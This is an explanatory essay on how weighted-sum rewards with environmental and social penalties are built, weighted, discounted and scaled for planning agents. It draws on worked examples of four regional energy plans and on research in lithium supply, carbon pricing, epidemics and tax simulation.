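# Weighted-sum rewards with social and environmental penalties: what the weights mean, how they are chosen and how they fail

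## What a weighted-sum reward is and how a planning agent uses it

A weighted-sum reward is a single number that scores a course of action on several criteria. The score starts from an economic gain, such as profit, and subtracts penalties for environmental and social harm. Each penalty is the amount of harm multiplied by a fixed number, its weight, which sets how much that harm counts. A planning agent, a computer system that chooses a sequence of actions, uses the score to compare its options and picks the one it expects to score highest. Researchers have built such agents to set carbon prices, time lockdowns, open mines and schedule data centres, so far mostly in simulators.

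The arithmetic of a weighted sum is simple, but choosing what goes into it is difficult. Someone has to decide which harms to measure, in what units, and how many dollars of profit a tonne of carbon dioxide or a household without electricity should cancel out. The agent then maximizes the reward exactly as specified, even if those choices were mistaken.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

Most of this work models the planning problem as a Markov decision process. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that situation. Each action changes the state, often partly by chance, and earns a *reward*, the score for that step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

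*Managing Geological Uncertainty in Critical Mineral Supply Chains* (Arief, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planner for the lithium supply of the United States. The state consists of the amount of lithium in each of four deposits (two American, two foreign), which mines are running, how much lithium the country has imported and mined so far, and the year. Each year the agent can explore a deposit, build a mine, close and restore one, or do nothing. It cannot see how large the deposits are. Exploring one costs $50 million and yields only a noisy estimate, so the policy must choose actions based on beliefs about the state. The reward for the year weighs profit against carbon dioxide, unmet demand, and a penalty for building an American mine before year ten, which represents the difficulty of winning permits and local consent.

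Adding up the rewards over a whole run gives the *return*, and the return is what the agent tries to make as large as possible. This is why an agent may accept a bad year, such as one spent paying for exploration, if better years follow. Many designers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

return = r(year 1) + γ · r(year 2) + γ² · r(year 3) + …

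Arief and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, to 0.97, so a tonne of emissions thirty years from now counts for about 40 per cent of a tonne today. The discount factor is another weight, applied to time rather than to a kind of harm, and is easy to overlook because it appears apart from the other weights in the formula. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return across the futures it considers possible, with each counted in proportion to its probability.

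### From a list of concerns to one number

Designers usually begin with concerns in plain words. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a pandemic planner that should avoid large numbers of critical patients, severe lockdowns except as a last resort, switching back and forth between restrictions, and tightening restrictions while infections are low. For each concern, the designer has to find something to measure at every step. Each measurement becomes a *component* of the reward, and the components together form the *reward vector*.

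A vector does not yet tell an agent what to do. As Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, explain, one policy may do better on the first component and worse on the second, and then neither is simply the better policy. Some further rule has to rank them. The weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation, is the simplest such rule:

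r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

Here r1 to rn are the components and w1 to wn are their weights. A component that measures a harm is a *penalty* and has to lower the total. Some designers put the minus sign inside the component (r2 is minus the emissions) and add everything up, while others keep the harm positive and subtract it. Both methods give the same total as long as the minus sign appears exactly once. It is missing from the formula printed by Arief and colleagues, which adds emissions and unmet demand to profit as positive quantities with positive weights. Read literally, the formula rewards pollution. The program itself appears to have had the signs right, since a policy of importing everything, which left about half of demand unmet, scored far below zero.

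### Four plans for a region

Suppose a regional energy planner must choose among four plans. The planner knows each plan's yearly profit, its yearly emissions, and how many households would lack a reliable supply under it.

| Plan | Profit ($m a year) | Emissions (kt CO2 a year) | Households without reliable supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 6,000 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 6,000 |
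| D | 50 | 52 | 1,000 |

The reward for a year is

r = profit in $m − wE × kilotonnes of CO2 − wS × thousands of households

with wE as the weight on emissions and wS as the weight on unreliable supply. Suppose, purely to show the arithmetic, that wE is 0.5 and wS is 5. Plan A then scores 100 − 50 − 20 = 30. Plan D scores 50 − 26 − 5 = 19, plan B scores 15, and plan C scores −20. An agent with this reward picks A. Over ten identical years without discounting, A's return is 300, and the ranking stays as it was.

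The formula shows no weight for profit because that weight is 1. Hayes and colleagues use a different convention, in which the weights are positive and sum to 1. Dividing 1, 0.5 and 5 by their total, 6.5, converts the weights to that form. It also divides every plan's score by 6.5, which leaves the plans in the same order, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

The planner can also apply the weights before or after adding up the years. Scoring each year and summing the scores gives the same result as totalling ten years of profit, emissions and outages and then weighting the totals. Standard planning algorithms depend on this equivalence because they build up the value of a run one step at a time. Hayes and colleagues point out that it generally doesn't hold for a non-linear rule. For example, a penalty that starts only when a decade's emissions pass a cap can't be split into ten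 separate yearly penalties unless the running total is part of the state.

The same property has the drawback that a weighted sum of these components doesn't reflect a planner's aversion to risk. Suppose one plan is certain to leave 4,000 households without reliable supply, and another has an even chance of leaving none or 8,000. If the plans are otherwise alike, their expected scores are equal, even if the planner is more concerned about the worst outcome than the average.

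### The Pareto front

Some comparisons need no weights. Suppose a fifth plan had a profit of $45m, emissions of 60 kt and 2,000 households without reliable supply. Plan D is better on all three counts, so it would score higher under any positive weights.

A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan beats it on one objective without being worse on another. All four plans in the table are Pareto-optimal. A earns the most, C emits the least and D leaves the fewest households without reliable supply, so every other plan is worse than each of these on at least one objective. B isn't the best on any objective, but C and D earn less than B, and A emits 30 kilotonnes more.

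The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes of all Pareto-optimal plans. Here it has four points, one for each row of the table. In larger problems it may have infinitely many, particularly if the agent can choose at random between actions. With positive weights, the highest-scoring plan is always Pareto-optimal, but some problems have Pareto-optimal plans that do not score highest under any weights.

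An engineer can find the Pareto front from the measurements alone. Choosing one plan from the front also requires a judgment about how much profit a kilotonne of CO2 or a thousand households' supply is worth, and the weights express that judgment.

### How different agents use the same score

The formula doesn't depend on how the agent works. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) used one weighted-sum reward to score seven quite different systems. Each had to set a global carbon price for each of seven five-year periods up to 2060, in a simulator that links energy, water, land, climate and the economy.

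Some of the seven search over complete price paths. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, treats a path as a list of seven numbers. It generates six paths, runs each through the simulator, and shifts its next six towards those with the higher returns. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the paths already tried, then tests a path for which the model predicts a large improvement. Neither method uses any information about climate or economics beyond the return the simulator gives for each path.

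Zhang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to act as the policy. At each step, the network observes the simulated world, sets a price and receives a reward. Training makes actions that led to better returns than expected more likely. They trained their networks in a simplified substitute for the simulator, then froze them for the evaluation.

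The language-model agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had no training on the task. At each step it received the current observations as text, along with its last three actions and their rewards, and replied with the next action. It received the rewards only as numbers in its prompt. In another system, the language model proposed ten starting paths and Bayesian optimisation continued the search from them.

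A score can also train a language model. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), four language-model agents place orders at different points of a supply chain, and one version of the reward is minus the cost of the whole system. The training method compares runs within a group and makes an ordering decision more likely if its run scored higher than the others.

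These methods can produce different plans from the same weighted sum. Arief and colleagues gave their lithium objective to integer programming, an exact optimisation technique that took the first estimates of the deposits as given, and to two tree-search planners, which simulate possible futures and revise their estimates as they explore. When the first estimates were about right, integer programming had the highest discounted return, at 1,755 against 1,632 and 1,678 for the tree searches. When the estimates were far off, the tree searches reached 1,814 and 1,973, while integer programming reached 1,751. Emissions in that second case also depended heavily on the method, even though the weights were identical: 280 and 229 megatonnes for the tree searches and 368 for integer programming. The parameters are illustrative, and Arief and colleagues caution that the differences need more statistical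 testing, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

### Where such rewards are in use, and why designers like them

The current examples are research systems with results from simulation. In supply chains, *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Optimisation* (Rachman, Tingey et al., 2025) scores production and deliveries on profit, greenhouse gas emissions and unequal service between markets. *MIRACL* (2026) uses the same three objectives. The carbon-price benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is an example from climate policy. For data-centre energy, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (Lee, Prabawa et al., 2026) rewards agents for computing throughput and subtracts electricity cost, carbon emissions and two kinds of dropped job. In pandemic response, *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and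 Liu, 2026) describes a lockdown planner with a weight of 1.0 on each day of lockdown and each infection, and 2.5 on each death.

Designers use a weighted sum instead of a reward vector largely for practical reasons. With one number to maximise, they can run a standard algorithm such as PPO unchanged, and anyone can tell which of two runs scored higher.

People can also inspect and change the weights. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025), whose reward weighs intensive-care load against the cost of restrictions, lets policymakers change the terms to suit their priorities. Lee and colleagues ran their data-centre agents with a carbon penalty and again with its weight at zero. With the penalty, emissions over a simulated day were 9.8 tonnes instead of 12.1, throughput was about 7 per cent lower, and 419 jobs were dropped instead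 of 45. The comparison gives only a rough estimate of how the weight trades completed jobs for lower emissions, because the agents without the penalty also had no information about the grid's carbon intensity, and the grid operator's own objective had no carbon term.

Hayes and colleagues doubt that visible weights lead to informed choices. They note that doubling the reward for power output need not double the power an agent produces. In practice, an engineer picks some penalties, trains the agent, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They call this a "semi-blind manual process" and object that it leaves engineers making trade-offs that belong to a government or whoever else is accountable for the decision. The objection is stronger for larger problems. With four plans in a table, anyone can work out what a change in wE would do. The lithium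 planner has up to thirteen options in each of thirty years, so the only way to find out is to run it.

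## What the weights say about values

Dividing one weight by another gives an *exchange rate*, the amount of one component that changes the score as much as one unit of the other. In the regional planner's reward, an extra kilotonne of CO2 lowers the score by wE and an extra $1m of profit raises it by 1, so wE million dollars of extra profit cancels one extra kilotonne.

With wE = 1, the rate is $1m per kilotonne, or $1,000 per tonne. If wS is also 1, a household that goes a year without reliable supply counts for $1,000. The weights also set a rate between the two harms, wS/wE, which here is one tonne of CO2 per household. The formula doesn't show this rate, and a designer who set both weights to 1 because that looked even-handed may never have thought about it.

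At these weights the four plans score as follows.

| Plan | Profit | Emissions penalty | Household penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 4 | −4 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 6 | −6 |
| D | 50 | 52 | 1 | −3 |

The agent picks B, although no plan leaves more households without reliable supply. B's profit exceeds its emissions penalty by $10m, and the penalty for its 6,000 households is only $6m. Plan B earns $30m more than D. The reward deducts $18m for the additional emissions and $5m for the additional 5,000 households, which leaves B $7m ahead. In the score, the extra profit offsets those households' loss even if they receive none of it.

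### What adding assumes

A weighted sum applies the same exchange rate at every level of harm. The hundredth kilotonne of CO2 costs $1m, just like the first. This is fairly reasonable for a single region's emissions, because they hardly change the global climate. It is less reasonable for power supply, because a region might cope with 1,000 households in difficulty by lending out generators but have no such remedy for 50,000. The rate is also the same whoever bears the harm, so a holiday home counts as much as a home where someone depends on a dialysis machine, unless the designer makes them separate components.

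A large enough gain elsewhere can also offset any loss. If plan B left 60,000 households without reliable supply instead of 6,000, its score would fall by 54, and another $54m of profit would restore it. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) describes additive scoring, including cost-benefit analysis, as "completely compensatory" for this reason.

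The remaining assumption is that components don't interact. Decision analysts call it *additive independence*. It belongs to the theory that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, on which Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, bases a set of university slides. Another set of lecture notes, *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, defines the condition with a pair of 50-50 gambles. Applied to the regional planner, they could be these:

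- Gamble 1: heads gives $100m profit and 1,000 households without supply; tails gives $20m and 6,000 households.
- Gamble 2: heads gives $100m profit and 6,000 households without supply; tails gives $20m and 1,000 households.

Each profit figure and each household figure has a probability of one half in both gambles, so the gambles differ only in how the figures are paired. Additive independence requires the planner to be indifferent between them, and a weighted sum gives both the same expected score, 60 − 3.5 × wS. Many planners would not be indifferent. In gamble 1, unlike gamble 2, the bad outcomes occur together, so the region has the most households to help when it has the least money.

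A weaker condition, *utility independence*, requires only that the planner's preferences among gambles on one component stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, the paper that introduced the condition, treats the additive formula as a special case. If household supply is utility independent of profit, but not the other way round, the lecture notes give the form

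u = g(profit) + h(profit) × u2(households)

Here h acts as a weight on households, and it can change with profit, for instance by rising when profit is low. Under additive independence, h is constant.

Additive independence allows components to be nonlinear. A designer could count each additional thousand households more heavily than the last and still add the terms together. Constant exchange rates require the stronger assumption that each component is linear in the quantity it measures, which a designer makes by multiplying raw tonnes by a fixed number.

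Even without gambles, the size of a score needs its own justification. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some published applications use mutual preferential independence to justify an additive formula but leave out the related assumptions about strength of preference. Mutual preferential independence roughly means that trade-offs among some components don't depend on the levels of the rest. Without the assumptions about strength of preference, the planner can say that B ranks above D, but the 7-point gap doesn't measure how much better B is.

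### Discounting as a weight on later harms

The discount factor changes the exchange rate between profit and emissions when they occur in different years. At the lithium planner's γ of 0.97, profit and emissions in year 31 both count for about 40 per cent of what they would in year 1, so the rate within that year is still $1,000 per tonne. But $1,000 of profit today cancels the penalty for about 2.5 tonnes emitted thirty years from now.

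Suppose a project earns $50m this year and commits the region to 100 kilotonnes of emissions in year 31. Without discounting, the project adds 50 − 100 = −50 to the return, and the agent rejects it. With γ = 0.97, it adds 50 − 40 = 10, and the agent accepts it, even though wE is the same in both cases. With discounting, an agent can also increase its return by delaying emissions without cutting them.

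Even a discount factor close to 1 can substantially reduce the weight given to later steps when a run is long. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a simulated tax planner with a discount factor of 0.998 over runs of 1,000 steps, so a rise in welfare at the last step counted for about 14 per cent as much as the same rise at the first.

Discounting profit makes sense because people can invest money they receive early. It is less clear that the same discount factor suits illness or a damaged climate. Martinez-Alier and colleagues quote the economist K. William Kapp, who accepted that discounting may give a precise sum but objected that we still have to decide whether to take a risk with human health.

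One response is to discount each component at its own rate. If profit has a discount factor of 0.97 and emissions have a factor of 1, the weight on emissions relative to profit grows every year, reaching about 2.5 times its starting value by year 31. The reward then has to depend on how much time has passed as well as on the region's current state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the general result in its title. A "non-Markovian" reward depends on history that the current state does not record. Standard planning algorithms assume that the current state is enough, so designers have a practical reason to use one discount factor for everything, whatever they think of its ethics.

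### The case for adding: Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It is about people rather than kinds of harm, and it connects how good a prospect is overall with how good it is for each person. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

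- The overall ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory. Some set of numbers, called utilities, can stand for the outcomes so that a gamble with a higher average utility always ranks higher.
- Each person's own ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory too.
- If every person finds gamble X at least as good as gamble Y, then X is at least as good overall. If someone also finds X strictly better, then X is better overall. This is the *ex ante* Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

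These premises imply that the overall value of a gamble is the sum of people's expected utilities, once each person's utility is put on a suitable scale.

An example with two towns shows why. Suppose each town can end up well off, with utility 1, or badly off, with utility 0. In gamble X, a coin toss makes both towns well off or both badly off. In gamble Y, the toss decides which town is well off, and the other is badly off. Each town's expected utility is one half in both gambles, so neither gamble is better for either town, and by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. That can hold only if the value of both towns doing well, measured from the case where both do badly, equals the sum of the values of each doing well alone. Overall value therefore has to be additive. This is the same test as additive independence, with towns in place of components.

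It is also what people who care about equality object to. Gamble X never leaves one town worse off than the other and gamble Y always does, so they prefer X. Greaves counts this among the principled reasons for rejecting the *ex ante* Pareto principle. The best reply is that if Y were improved slightly, so that both towns now favoured it, a planner with a strong enough preference for equality would still impose X on them. Greaves also cites the economist Peter Diamond, who doubted that the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. When only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin may be fairer than handing it to one of them, even though the outcomes are equally good.

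*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the overall utility is still approximately a weighted sum when a group only nearly meets the premises.

Harsanyi's theorem gives less support to a planning agent's reward than it may seem to. It doesn't supply the weights, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that a theorem of this type can't guarantee equal weight for each person's utility unless the utility scales are already comparable between people. The theorem also adds utilities, whereas the reward adds quantities such as tonnes and dollars. A person's utility may rise steeply with the first $10,000 of income and hardly at all with the tenth $10,000. Harsanyi's sum allows for that, but a fixed price per tonne or per household does not.

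The premises also require everyone to use the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that the theorem fails when the preferences to be combined rest on different subjective probabilities. This is a serious restriction in climate policy, where people disagree about both how likely severe damage is and how bad it would be.

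Scholars have long disputed whether the quantity being added is well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices among gambles and might not measure how well someone's life is going. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one. Even if Greaves is right, the designer still has to work out how profit, emissions and outages affect people's well-being.

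Some machine-learning work applies the theorem to objectives instead of people. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version for reinforcement learning and uses it to identify aims that no single reward can express. One is to make the worst-performing component as good as possible, which reduces to an ordinary reward only in trivial cases, such as when the same component is always the worst. The mathematics also applies to components, but the justification is weaker. The Pareto principle is persuasive for people because each person's interests deserve respect, whereas emissions and profit have no interests. Assuming the principle for them comes close to assuming additive independence.

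Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, also appeal to Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses his theorem to justify training a language model on the sum of its users' utilities. It says in a footnote that its utilities cover definite outcomes, whereas the theorem's cover gambles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this line of argument on practical, political and foundational grounds. Its practical objection is that even someone who accepts the sum of utilities as the ideal may often do better with a different rule for combining preferences.

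### Values with no common unit

The objection from *incommensurability* is that some values have no common unit of measurement, so any exchange rate between them is invented. Martinez-Alier and colleagues trace it to a 1919 example from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Two factories make the same quantity of the same product, one with 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other with 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, wages and the price of coal determine which is cheaper. A planner without prices has to decide whether saving 60 tons of coal is worth the labour of 100 more people. Neurath thought the answer depended on whether solar heat or water power would replace coal, and on how much one feared that later generations would freeze. He saw no way to express these considerations in a single unit.

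The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek replied that resources could not be used rationally without a common unit. Mises added that money can indirectly measure some losses that have no price. The beauty of a waterfall has no price, but a hydroelectric scheme that spoils it also drives away tourists, whose spending can be counted. Oskar Lange and Fred Taylor, who defended socialist planning, accepted the need for a common unit and proposed that planners adjust their prices by trial and error, much as engineers now adjust reward weights.

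Martinez-Alier and colleagues side with Neurath. They distinguish *strong comparability*, where a single term such as "better" ranks all the options, from *weak comparability*, where the conflict between values can't be removed but people can still choose rationally by using judgment. They argue that a place can be a good habitat and a bad site for a port without there being any further answer to how good it is as such, just as a good economist isn't necessarily a good person. They object to deciding by price alone, though not to putting prices on nature. They mention the Uwa of Colombia, who declared their land sacred to keep out oil companies, a claim that a higher bid would not have addressed.

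In environmental planning, the dispute is between *weak sustainability* and *strong sustainability*. Under weak sustainability, a society may run down forests or fisheries if it builds enough factories, roads and other capital in exchange. Strong sustainability holds that some natural stocks must not decline, because they are critical and manufactured capital can't readily replace them. Martinez-Alier and colleagues argue that a method based on trade-offs always implies weak sustainability. They favour methods that can limit compensation, for example with a veto threshold. If the regional planner vetoed every plan that left more than 5,000 households without reliable supply, B and C would be rejected whatever they earned.

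The strongest reply is that any choice implies an exchange rate, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose the planner accepts $1,000 per tonne but picks D over B by judgment alone. D earns $30m less and saves emissions worth $18m, so the planner has given up $12m to keep 5,000 households supplied. Each household's supply must be worth at least $2,400 to that planner. If the same planner then refuses to connect other households at $1,500 each, the region could have served more people for the same money, and stating the rate in advance would have exposed the mistake.

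This shows that consistent planners behave locally as if they had exchange rates, but not that those rates are fixed, as they are in a weighted sum. The choice of D sets a lower limit of $2,400 for these particular households and doesn't show what the planner would accept for 50,000. A planner can also be consistent without having a finite rate, by ranking one value strictly above another. And the $2,400 figure was derived from the choice, so it can't have been the reason for it. Neurath's defenders can therefore accept the arithmetic and still hold that judgment came first.

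A person who cannot rank some options can be formally represented by a set of utility functions instead of one. That person prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's approach to such people. It criticises an earlier rule for giving the planner too much freedom, because the planner could end up with a different set of functions even if all individuals shared the same set. For a weighted-sum reward, the equivalent would be a range of acceptable weights, and the planner would recommend a plan outright only if it scores best for every weighting in the range.

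Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about language models in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They use "value flattening" for the collapse of several objectives into one weighted sum. They argue that a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious breach of safety, and that someone who sees only the total can't tell which objective was sacrificed. They want vector-valued objectives and firm priorities for such cases, but would keep ordinary training methods for routine requests.

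Their experiment supports this only indirectly. They gave four models 91 difficult prompts and judged that 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses handled the conflict, disagreement or ambiguity properly. They did not compare models trained on a weighted sum with models trained another way, so the low figure can't be attributed to the weighted sum. The complaint about lost information holds without the experiment, and it is easy to address in part. An agent needs one number to choose by, but the people overseeing it can look at every component. For Plan B, they can see the 6,000 households in the table above, which they could not learn about from its score of 4.

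### Two definitions of welfare in a simulated economy

The AI Economist experiments show how much the judgment of a tax policy can depend on the definition of social good. In a simulated world, workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses to earn coins. A planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers and the planner all learn through reinforcement learning, so the workers adapt to the taxes, in some cases by bunching income into particular years to pay less.

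The planner's reward was the change in social welfare, for which Zheng and colleagues used two definitions. One is a weighted sum over people:

welfare = ω1·u1 + ω2·u2 + … + ωN·uN

Each worker's utility, u, rises with coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with labour. The weight ω is proportional to one divided by the worker's coins, so a worker with 10 coins has ten times the weight of a worker with 100. The other definition is a product:

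welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It ranges from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all workers own the same amount.

The product of equality and productivity does not trade one for the other at a constant rate. When equality is 0.5, raising it by 0.01 offsets a productivity loss of about 2 per cent. At 0.8, the same rise offsets a loss of only about 1.2 per cent. If equality is zero, raising productivity does not increase the product. The product also leaves out effort, so a tax that makes everyone work harder for slightly more coins can raise the product while lowering the weighted sum.

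In the first version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained the planner on the product of equality and productivity, with four workers. It scored 16 per cent higher than the next best system, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets rates using the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower. The choice of the product as the objective had already determined whether that gain in equality was worth the loss in productivity.

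People recruited online played a simplified version of the game for real money under a fixed tax schedule from the AI planner. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity. It did significantly better than every alternative on inverse-income-weighted utility, which was measured in a separate batch of games.

In the 2021 experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained a separate planner for each definition. Its gains over the Saez formula were these:

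| Workers | Inverse-income-weighted utility | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 8% | over 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

With four workers the two definitions led to similar tax schedules. With ten the schedules diverged, and overall rates were lower under the product.

In the same simulator, the ranking of the two conventional tax systems depended on the formula for welfare. The Saez formula always beat a stylised version of the 2018 US federal income tax on inverse-income-weighted utility, but the federal schedule often beat Saez on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

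Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI planner's advantage suggestive rather than decisive, because it depends on the welfare function and on people responding to tax only in ways the simulator allows. Later planners that Rawat surveys work with up to ten thousand simulated households, which makes the economy more realistic, but someone still has to choose the welfare function.

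## From measurements to penalty terms: units, ranges and shape

In the regional example, a weight of 1 on emissions meant $1,000 per tonne only because profit was in millions of dollars and emissions were in kilotonnes. Before applying a weight, the designer chooses which quantity to measure, where to start counting, how fast the penalty grows with the harm, and how to scale the result. Any of these choices can change which plan scores highest, even if the weights stay the same.

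### The quantity and the baseline

In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a building controller's emissions penalty is the energy used in a step, times the carbon intensity of the grid at that moment, times 0.001. The controller therefore gains by using electricity when the grid is cleaner, which would not be true if the penalty measured energy alone. The 0.001 sets how much emissions count relative to a second term, for temperatures outside the comfort range.

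Social harms are harder to measure. Rachman and colleagues measure how unequally a supply chain serves its markets. They take the share of demand met in each market and add up the differences between every pair. With two markets, the measure is 1 if one gets everything it wants and the other gets nothing. It is 0 if both get half of what they want, and also if both get nothing.

The penalty also depends on the period over which inequality is measured. The learning agents in that work incur a penalty for each day's inequality between the markets, while the version for an evolutionary algorithm measures it over the whole run. Suppose two markets have equal demand, and a firm fully supplies only the first on odd days and only the second on even days. The daily measure is then at its maximum every day, but the whole-run measure is zero.

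The *baseline* is the level of harm that counts as zero. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) measures a controller's energy savings against the rule-based controller that previously ran the building. Over a run of fixed length, subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't affect the choice. If the regional planner measures emissions from a baseline of 60 kilotonnes, every plan's score rises by 60 × wE and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the planner gives no credit for emissions below the baseline. Plans C and D would then both have an emissions penalty of zero, although C emits 32 kilotonnes less than D.

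### What each shape tells the agent

The next choice is how the penalty grows with the harm. The table applies four penalty shapes to the number of households without reliable supply, in thousands. All weights are 1, and the profit and emissions terms are unchanged.

| Household penalty | A (4) | B (6) | C (6) | D (1) | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 | B |
| Squared | 16 | 36 | 36 | 1 | D |
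| Zero up to 5, then linear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Linear, clipped at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | B |

A linear penalty adds the same amount for every household without supply, here $1,000. A squared penalty adds more for each further household as the total grows, from about $2,000 when 1,000 are already without supply to about $12,000 when 6,000 are. An agent with a squared penalty works hardest to avoid large failures and largely ignores small ones, because restoring supply to the last 100 households reduces the penalty by an average of only $100 each.

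A penalty that is zero up to a threshold does not count harm below it. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020) uses one for hospital overload. Its planner manages a simulated town of 1,000 people, with room for 10 critical patients, and moves between five stages of restrictions. The reward has no penalty for the first ten critical patients and subtracts 0.04 a day for each one above that. The strictest stage subtracts 0.1 a day, the same as two and a half patients over capacity. The reward has no term for deaths. This shape suits the stated aim of keeping hospitals within capacity, but it would be a poor choice if the aim were to prevent severe illness. The paper describes its conversion of stages into penalties as arbitrary and says that real policymakers would use economic figures.

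Clipping has the opposite effect, because harm above a limit adds nothing to the penalty. If plan B left 60,000 households without supply instead of 6,000, the clipped penalty would still be 4 and B would still win. Designers clip penalties so that a few extreme cases don't dominate what the agent learns, but extreme harm is often what they most want to avoid. The epidemic planner in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* has one penalty that rises in proportion to the number of intensive-care patients and another for restrictions. Above 6,000 patients, a flat penalty of 100,000 replaces both. On such a day, the 20,000th patient adds nothing to the penalty, and a full lockdown is penalised no more than no restrictions at all. The agent can still gain by getting back below 6,000 later, but if it can't do that within its 100-day planning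 horizon, its reward is the same however many patients there are.

Some penalties have only two levels. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017), the comfort penalty is 0 when the temperature a passenger feels is within one degree of 24°C, and 1 otherwise. A cabin that feels like 40°C gets the same penalty as one that feels like 26°C, so cooling it from 40°C to 30°C does not by itself reduce the penalty. The smart-building controller mentioned above has a bonus that shrinks as the air moves away from the preferred temperature, from 1 at no difference to 0.09 at 10°F. Just beyond 10°F, the bonus becomes a penalty of 10. Moving from 5°F to 10°F away lowers the reward by 0.08, and the next fraction of a degree lowers it by about 10.

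Most of the building controllers use a simpler form, with no penalty inside a comfort range and a linear penalty outside it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) does this for eight zones with a range of 20 to 26°C, so that the learning algorithm gets a signal from every degree of improvement outside the range. *SINERGYM* (2024), a simulator for such controllers, also offers an exponential penalty. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) rejects that option because it makes temperature deviations count for more than increases in power use, which biases the trade-off toward comfort before anyone sets a weight.

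### Units and effective weights

If the weights stay at 1 and only the units change, each of the four plans can win.

| Units entered, all weights 1 | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Profit in $m, emissions in kilotonnes, households in thousands | B |
| Same, but profit in dollars | A |
| Same, but emissions in tonnes | C |
| Same, but households counted singly | D |

With emissions in tonnes, plan A's penalty is 100,000 and its profit is 100. One tonne cancels $1m, so profit is irrelevant and the agent picks C, which has the lowest emissions. With profit in dollars and emissions in kilotonnes, one kilotonne cancels $1, so the agent picks the most profitable plan whatever the harm. The weights are 1, 1 and 1 in all four cases, so a designer who reads only the weights would miss the difference.

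A component's *effective weight* is the influence it actually has. For a linear penalty, this is the *nominal weight*, the one written in the formula, multiplied by every factor that the designer or the software applies to the raw measurement. If emissions are in tonnes and profit is in millions of dollars, the designer needs a factor of 0.001 to restore a penalty of $1,000 per tonne. Unit errors are worse with a squared penalty. Counting households individually instead of in thousands multiplies a linear penalty by a thousand and a squared one by a million.

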